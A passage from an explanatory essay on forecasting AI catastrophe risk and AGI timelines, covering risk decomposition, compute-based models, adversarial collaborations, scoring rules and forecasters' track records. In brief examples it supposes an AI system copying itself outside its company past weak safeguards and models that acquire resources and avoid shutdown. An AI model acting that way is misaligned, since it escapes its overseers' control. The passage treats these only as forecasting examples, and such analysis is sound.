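The product is 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people for the overall risk directly, their average answer was 23.2%. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the respondents weren't answering at random. But he recruited them from online communities that worry about AI, so the figures don't represent the views of experts in general.

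Breaking up a question makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it also makes it easy to get a low answer by adding steps. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%. If a forecaster splits each step in two and still gives every new step 80%, the answer falls to 7%, although the danger hasn't changed. To stay consistent, the forecaster would have to give each new step about 89%.

People also tend to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone estimates a 50% chance that an AI system tries to copy itself outside its company, and a 50% chance that the company's safeguards are too weak to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 25%. But if such attempts happen mostly at careless companies, the chance of weak safeguards given an attempt might be 90%, which would make the risk 45%.

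Leaving out other routes to the same outcome is the opposite mistake. The survey's average answers imply about a 27% chance that the first two steps happen and somebody then deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. Bates's calculation rightly excludes these cases because he was estimating a different danger, but treating his 18.7% as the total risk from AGI would ignore them. If a third of those attempts succeeded, the total would be more than 27%.

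Bates's main argument concerns how unsure people are about each step. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, and for each one a forecaster thinks the chance is either 90% or 10% but has no idea which. She might call each step 50% and report a risk of 12.5%. Her actual position is this:

| Steps whose chance is really 90% | How likely this is | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
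| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average risk is still 12.5%, but there is an even chance that the risk is below 1%, because one low number in the chain makes the whole product small. When Bates applied this reasoning to his survey, his best estimate of the risk fell to 1.6%, and he concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be under 3%. He didn't use an ordinary average of the possible risks for his best estimate because he thinks such averages mislead.

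Whether an average misleads depends on its use. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should care about the average, since a one-in-eight chance of facing a 73% risk is worth a lot of money to avoid. A foundation choosing what to research should care more about the spread. Bates recommends finding out whether we face the high risk or the low one, for instance by studying whether alignment will be easy. He also says that most precautions worth taking before his essay are still worth taking.

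The low typical figure depends on the doubts about each step being independent. If one mistaken view of AI would make the forecaster wrong about all three steps, the risk is either 72.9% or 0.1%, and the average rises to 36.5%. Bates warns that his result holds only if every step is necessary.

### Forecasting from computing power

Other forecasters start from measurable inputs to AI development, mainly computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI, and then when someone could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, also writing for Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2020. She estimated the computation required by comparing it with biology, for example with how much computation a human brain performs before adulthood. She then projected hardware prices, budgets and improvements in training methods. Her median estimate was about 2050, and two years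 later she moved it to about 2040.

A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Suppose that AGI needs a thousand times as much computation as the largest training run so far. Companies make their largest runs four times bigger every year, and better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of 2.5, slightly slower than Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. The gap then shrinks tenfold each year and closes in three years. The other possibilities are:

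| Computation needed, compared with the largest run so far | Gap shrinks tenfold a year | Gap shrinks about threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times as much | 3 years | 6 years |
| A million times as much | 6 years | 12 years |
| A billion times as much | 9 years | 18 years |

The strength of this method is that a large error in the requirement causes only a modest error in the date. If the fast growth continues, a forecaster who underestimates the requirement by a factor of a million will predict a date only six years too early.

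Computation may not keep growing fourfold each year, though. After nine years at that rate, the largest run would use about 260,000 times as much computation as today's largest. If a run costs $1 billion now and computation becomes ten times cheaper by then, that run would cost $26 trillion, nearly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. Nobody will spend that, so the table's estimate of nine years is too short unless methods or chips improve much faster.

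The weakest input is the estimate of how much computation AGI requires. Yudkowsky, who expects AGI sooner than most people do, objected in 2021 that brains and computers work so differently that knowing how much computation one uses barely helps to estimate how much the other needs. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far less alarmed about AI, also distrust the comparison with the brain. And if Deutsch's followers are right that AGI needs a new idea, a forecaster could predict computing power perfectly and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

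According to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s, but the influential models lack independent validation. They want people outside the AI companies to challenge the assumptions, publish how much the results shift when an input changes, and compare the predictions with what happens, as others already do with climate and economic models. Some readers may also want to check the report itself, because language models drafted most of it before RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

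### Looking for early signs

None of these methods settles a dispute between someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and someone who puts it at 0.1%. The two people can't wait until 2100 to see who was right, but they might find a question they disagree on that will be answered much sooner. Forecasters call such a question a crux if the answer would change either person's mind about the risk.

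The Forecasting Research Institute organised a search for cruxes in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis*.

One project brought together eleven sceptics, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and eleven people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended most of the concerned participants. The two groups debated online for eight weeks and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

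Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into questions that would have an answer by 2030, and asked everyone how likely each event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. By an existential catastrophe they meant human extinction, or a collapse so deep that humanity stays tiny or destitute for a million years. The groups' median answers on the main questions were:

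| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (asked at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (asked at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
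| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release, not because of the debate.

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by how much its answer would change people's estimates on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk to about 23%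 if it didn't happen. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there is a 20% chance that they will soon raise it to 1%, because a 20% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.2%. They can consistently allow at most a 10% chance of that change. Anyone with a very low estimate should expect most new evidence to leave it low, so expecting this doesn't show a closed mind. The sceptics did name findings that would multiply their estimate by ten or more, such as two AI disasters in which increasing numbers of people died.

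Several often-debated subjects turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither the median concerned participant nor the median sceptic would have changed their estimate at all on learning that the American economy had grown by 4% a year until 2030, or that AI had written several academic review articles and best-selling apps by itself. Other questions mattered to only one side. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics wanted evidence that AI systems were seeking power, and cared more about whether anyone would develop a technology able to kill everybody.

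Each group's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and five well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. Following people whose judgement you trust can be sensible, since they may have noticed something you missed. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may respond to evidence much too slowly.

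The remaining disagreement was largely about speed and what follows once AI surpasses people. Nearly everyone expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to displace humans, that killing everybody would be hard even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to warnings. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the harm that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often done to less intelligent ones. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did.

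In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. The organisers concluded that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out the claim that many things must go right, which was first on that group's own list. So the sceptics may have understood their opponents less well than the organisers thought.

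Another reader took the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence against the group. It is some evidence, but those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and the sceptics' arguments didn't change their opponents' views much either. Modest results are also common when opponents collaborate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

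The project included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would respond to a long debate. It also doesn't rule out better cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* tests another way of finding them, in which experts map out how one event would change the chance of the next. Eight forecasters, nearly all superforecasters, judged the resulting questions about nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

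### Pooling opinions and predicting other forecasters

When forecasters disagree, we can still combine their estimates. Suppose 100 forecasters estimate the year when something will happen, and each is typically 20 years out, some too early and some too late. If their errors are independent, they will mostly cancel, and the average will typically be only two years out. But if all the forecasters also rely on the same faulty data, which pushes every estimate ten years later, the average will be about ten years out. Adding another 10,000 forecasters who use the same data won't reduce that error.

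The combined forecast also depends on the method of averaging. The final medians of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%, and their simple average is about 10%. Many forecasters prefer to turn the probabilities into odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives 1.7% here. If the most extreme sceptic's final estimate of 0.0001% replaces the sceptics' median, the simple average is still 10% but the other method gives 0.05%. The simple average barely changes with how low the sceptic's estimate is, whereas one very confident person can greatly lower the average of the odds. Researchers can check which method does better on questions that have answers, but nobody can check that for extinction.

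It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when their forecasts cannot yet be tested. Karger, Tetlock and others have proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute. Forecasters predict what other capable forecasters will say, and earn more the closer they get. If I think you are working hard to find the right answer, my best guess about your estimate is my own best guess about the truth. So I have a reason to research the question properly even though nobody will ever score me against the outcome.

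This works only if I expect you to look for the truth. Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, rather than the ones they find prettiest. Similarly, if I suspect that you and everyone else will say 1% because it sounds respectable, I should say 1% too, even if I have good evidence for 10%.

The XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' estimates. Hadshar, who analysed the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that people who do this well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. It is unclear whether they are also more accurate about the distant future, and she warns that groupthink could produce the same scores. Participants who were better at predicting others' opinions gave lower estimates of existential risk. That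 might be because they were better forecasters, or because they had a better sense of what a typical forecaster finds reasonable.

The XPT also gives some reason to suspect that many people carry the same bias from one question to another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. This could be reasonable if all three depend on how well governments handle dangerous technology. It could also mean that some people are gloomy and others cheerful, whatever the subject. If so, averaging their forecasts might help, but only if the group has the right proportion of each, which nobody knows.

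Agreement between different methods can mislead in the same way. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues find this significant because they regard the methods as independent, but they are only partly independent. AI researchers who answer surveys may have read the compute-based models, people who bet on AGI may have read both, and everyone sees the same benchmark results. If those benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at real work, all three methods could give dates that are too early. A forecaster who saw the mistake would disagree with the average and score badly at predicting other people's forecasts.

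## How can these forecasts be checked, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasters predict one another's answers only when they can't wait for the event. Many forecasts have now reached their deadlines, including some that experts made 25 years ahead and several dozen from the XPT, so we can compare them with what happened. Doing that fairly requires a rule for scoring probabilities.

### How to score a probability

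The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The logarithmic score, or log score, is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are again better. A forecast of 90% scores −ln(0.9), or 0.11, if the event happens and −ln(0.1), or 2.30, if it doesn't.

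Suppose Ann and Ben forecast which of five AI companies will release a new model this month. Ann knows that about 40% of such companies do so in a typical month, and gives each of them 40%. Ben looks into each company's plans. Two of the five release a model:

| Company | New model? | Ann | Brier | Log | Ben | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
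| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 3 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 5 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Average | | | 0.24 | 0.67 | | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, since two of her five 40% forecasts came true. But her forecasts don't distinguish one case from another, just like a forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning, and she scores barely better than someone who always says 50%. Ben's forecasts do help with this, and his scores are much better. Statisticians can split the Brier score into two parts, one for poor calibration and one for failing to separate the events that happen from those that don't. Ann's 0.24 comes entirely from the second part.

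Under both scores, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If they say 0% to sound decisive, they can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Brier and log scores differ most when something happens that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. If one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it one in a million, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00. Their log scores are 4.6 and 13.8, and someone who said 0% gets an infinitely bad log score. The log score is better suited to forecasts of catastrophe, where people disagree about whether the chance is closer to 1% or one in a million.

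### Do exact numbers carry information?

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested the common suspicion that a forecaster who says 65% instead of "likely" is only pretending to be precise. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, all from the forecasting tournament that first identified superforecasters. An American intelligence research agency ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

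The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broader category, as if the forecaster had used words, and scored it again. With three categories, for example, anything from 67% to 100% became 83%. If the extra detail had been noise, rounding would have done no harm. Instead, scores usually got worse. The median increases in the Brier score were:

| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
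|---|---|---|
| Two categories, as in "we judge that it will happen" | 22% | 142% |
| Three categories, as in low, moderate and high confidence | 7% | 55% |
| Seven categories, from "remote" to "almost certain" | 1% | 10% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses from rounding are so large partly because their scores were so good to begin with. If someone says 98% and the event happens, rounding the forecast to 75% raises the Brier score from 0.0004 to 0.06. But rounding also reduced accuracy for untrained people who worked alone, though their losses were smaller.

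This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions about politics than ordinary words convey, but weaker evidence about AI in 2100. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and nobody had to answer in words, so we don't know how well they would have done that way. When Friedman and colleagues rounded probabilities under about 14% using seven categories, the Brier score on the typical question improved slightly for all forecasters together, but superforecasters' scores got much worse. Most people's distinctions between small probabilities may therefore contain little information, and most estimates of extinction from AI are small.

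### Can anyone detect an exaggerated small risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

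They compare G's average penalty with the effect of luck. If an event's true probability is *p* and someone reports *q*, their expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term is the same for F and G, so G's penalty for saying 1% is (0.01 − *p*)². Averaged over values of *p* from 0 to 1%, this is 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability that low, so G's average penalty over all events is about 0.00000033. For the log score, the same steps give a penalty of about 0.01/4, or 0.0025, on the rare events and 0.000025 over all events.

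Luck affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average of *N* scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/*N*). After a hundred million forecasts, that is about 0.00003, roughly G's penalty on the log score. After a trillion, it is about 0.0000003, roughly the penalty on the Brier score. Luck and the penalty are therefore about equal at their figures, and being 95% sure would take several times as many forecasts.

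However, the calculation treats the two forecasters' luck as separate, as if each had forecast a different set of events. Tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions. F and G would then give the same answer to 99 questions out of 100 and get the same score on each, whatever happened. Luck would separate them only on the rare events:

- If a rare event happens, G does better than F by ln(0.01/*p*) on the log score, or by about 2(0.01 − *p*) on the Brier score.
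- If it doesn't happen, G does worse by about 0.01 − *p* on the log score, or by 0.01² − *p*² on the Brier score.

From these we can calculate the average and variance of the gap between the two forecasters. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, there must be about 2.7 × variance/(average gap)² questions, where 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the usual multiplier for one-sided 95% confidence.

| Questions and score | Average gap | Variance of the gap | Questions needed |
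|---|---|---|---|
| All events, log score | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 110,000 |
| All events, Brier score | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | about 80,000 |
| Only events under 1%, log score | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | about 1,100 |
| Only events under 1%, Brier score | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | about 800 |

These figures are rough, because the formula is less accurate when few events happen. But we can check the last two rows by counting. If G gives each of 1,000 events a 1% chance, we should expect ten to happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so only about five will, and G's forecasts start to look too high.

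An organiser could catch G with about a thousand well-chosen questions, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call exaggerated small risks "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has done this. The tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied had only 380 questions, and many were about events that had a substantial chance of happening.

Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions, but still too many to be practical. If someone gives a 1% chance to events that practically never happen, about 300 questions without a single event would be strong evidence against their forecasts, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. The same test of the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of extinction from AI would take nearly 800 questions. These would have to be independent and about events comparable to human extinction, and nobody could write that many. The part of the argument that still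 holds is therefore mostly the reference class problem, along with the fact that existing records are short.

Short records can hide an *underestimate* just as well, so a few years without a disaster don't show that the people with the lowest estimates were right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that scoring is extremely sensitive to underestimates, because someone who said 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, but there is no such penalty until it does. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 38 unrelated disasters that really have a 1% chance. There is a 68% chance that none occurs, and then this forecaster will score better than someone who correctly said 1% for each.

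Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters who are unsure of a small risk will protect their scores by reporting the top of their range, but the scoring rules reward them for reporting the average. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 2% or one in a million does best by saying 1%. That figure doesn't exaggerate what the forecaster believes, though it may look high to a reader who wants the more typical value.

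### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

While working at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants based on guesses about the distant future, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a track record in the many long-range forecasts that people made decades ago. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn very little from them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet's predecessors were growing throughout those years, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions. Another vague forecast from that year was of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Other forecasts were clear but hard to check. One gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that could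 settle it conflicted, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. If half of someone's predictions come true, they did well if they gave each one a 50% chance, but terribly if they gave each one 90%. We also usually can't tell how hard the questions were, because nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. Anyone can get a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. In most of the projects Muehlhauser found, nobody seems to have planned to check the predictions, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

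Graders can also misjudge forecasts. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, in which the graders treated each one as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that a network of space communication stations would have in 1985, but the graders marked it wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already there in 1972. Another forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but the graders marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing conclusions from the study.

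He found the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research more useful. From the 1980s onwards, Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on precise questions about politics and economics, then scored them. The experts were not very accurate on forecasts for one or two years ahead, but Open Philanthropy shows that they were only slightly worse on forecasts mostly for three to five. The typical gap between their probabilities and the actual frequencies grew from about 15 percentage points to 16, and the share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. This drop is smaller than Tetlock's often-cited finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead would suggest.

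### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked some of his experts about the next 25 years, and by 2022 he could score their answers. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group did the same for changes to 40 borders, including secessions. Some participants specialised in the subject, and the others were well-informed professionals from other fields.

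The table gives their average Brier scores beside those of a rule that always predicts no change:

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Borders: always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
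| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

In forecasts 25 years ahead, both groups beat the no-change rule on both subjects. They also beat a rule that always gave, as its probability, the share of countries or borders that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists did clearly better than the other group, mainly because they were better at telling which countries would get the weapons. Both groups were well calibrated, so the specialists had the same kind of advantage that Ben has over Ann.

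*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. Guessing would give 50%. Nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25 years, while non-specialists fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

In their 25-year forecasts, the specialists gave India an average of 75%, North Korea 72% and Pakistan 71%, all of which tested nuclear weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers. The non-specialists gave each a little over 50%. The specialists' largest error was giving Iran 52%. They gave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan 5% or less, although all three had the money and technology to build a bomb.

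The follow-up adopts an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks expertise helps when causes are regular but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists know how to look for them. Borders change in too many ways for general knowledge to help much. If he is right, forecasters should predict AI's measurable inputs, such as computing power, better than they predict how governments and markets will react to AI, though Tetlock didn't test either kind of forecast.

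The study is small, and Tetlock and his colleagues gave forecasters a good chance of success by choosing subjects that change slowly. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and two of those count twice because both groups forecast them. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of 10%, which led them to answer 0% about two-thirds of the time. Still, the study is enough to refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead.

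It doesn't show that anyone can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe. In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%, so the specialists got better scores when it didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war in that period would have given the others the better scores. We can't tell whether the specialists understood the risk better or the world was lucky. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave similar estimates, 40% and 42%.

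### What the XPT has shown so far

The XPT tested whether people who forecast the near future well also agree about the distant future. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations, and used reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody could grade in time.

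By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters for extinction from any cause. The experts may not have been typical of their fields. According to a reader quoting the full report, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. Another reader notes that about half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of superforecasters.

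By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians:

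| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four results like this in a row look worse than one, which would prove little, but they aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier contest about benchmarks, where AI researchers' forecasts improved in the second year but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

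Participants made the opposite mistake about green technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. So we can't correct these forecasters' other predictions by assuming that every technology will arrive sooner than they say.

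Across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the experts did better on the AI questions. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They don't trust any estimate of extinction risk, but they say that if we must use one, it should be the superforecasters', because past research found that subject experts forecast less well.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's and probably beat the no-change rule, but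 it didn't beat the trend rule. Anyone who publishes a forecast about AI should give the forecast they would get by extending the trend and explain why their own is better.

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risks. The most important result for the dispute about extinction is that the correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. Neither people who dismiss the danger nor people who fear AI can claim that the more accurate forecasters tended to share their view.

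The experts, who were more worried, were also less wrong about the AI questions, which are arguably the only ones that matter here. That is only a small point in their favour, because there were very few AI questions, the two groups differed in many other ways, and a person can be right that AI will soon win a mathematics medal and wrong that it will kill everyone. Another reader of the institute's announcement points out that some of the strongest performers in a separate yearly contest, including the Samotsvety team, give higher estimates of AI catastrophe than most superforecasters. The reader admits that this is a tiny sample and that these forecasters tend to belong to the same community.

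More of the questions have a 2030 deadline. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about superintelligence for decades, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the log score will be 4.6 for the superforecasters and 2.4 for the experts.

### Errors in both directions since 2022

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT, and forecasters have had time to learn since then, but some still seem to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median member of its expert panel was substantially underestimating progress (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, 2026). METR's time horizons also grew much faster than their earlier trend.

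*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Early in 2026 its writers compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated very roughly that measurable quantities had advanced at 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a year of the story takes about a year and a half. Most of the predictions they couldn't quantify were on schedule. They were assessing their own predictions, and had to decide how to combine very different measures. The scenario was a fast case from the start, so the result counts more against readers who took 2027 as the team's central forecast than against the team.

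A forecaster can also overestimate one measure of AI progress while underestimating another. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a writer who had registered predictions in December 2024 for the end of 2025 found that AI's benchmark scores had risen somewhat less than predicted, while AI companies' revenue had grown much more. The common view is that people make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating how useful AI is. One person's answers to eleven questions can't overturn that view, but they show why anyone who says "AI is moving faster than expected" needs to specify which measure they mean.

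Forecasts of AGI can't yet be compared with an outcome, only with each other. In Katja Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The equivalent year for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2022 respondents also expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but 80,000 Hours points out that it could clearly do so by 2024. This error is better evidence that the researchers were too cautious than the change in their AGI dates, because it concerns something that has actually happened.

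Metaculus users have recently moved the other way. According to 80,000 Hours, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2031 in December 2024, but 2033 by early 2026. Part of that change can be explained without any evidence of slower AI progress. Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates, so the median should drift slightly later unless something else happens. A long run of revisions in one direction would be more worrying, because forecasters who can predict that next year's evidence will make them raise their probability of AGI by 2035 should raise it now.

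## What separates calibrated doubt from dogmatic scepticism?

Calibrated doubters and dogmatic sceptics can be hard to tell apart, because they may both say that AI is very unlikely to do something. A calibrated doubter commits to an estimate, even a rough one, and changes it when the evidence changes. A dogmatic sceptic has doubts that no obtainable evidence would remove, or doubts only one side's claims.

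### Three people and the same evidence

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take over AI research by 2030, while Tom puts it at 2% and Iris at 0%. Researchers then publish three independent findings, each five times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false.

The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each finding multiplies a person's odds by five. Tom starts at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. After three findings his odds are 125 to 49, which is a probability of 125/174, or 72%.

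| | Maya | Tom | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| After one finding | 83% | 9% | 0% |
| After two | 96% | 34% | 0% |
| After three | 99% | 72% | 0% |

Tom's estimate started close to Iris's but ended much closer to Maya's. Iris's estimate can't change because she started at zero, and five times zero is zero. A starting probability of 100% would have been just as fixed.

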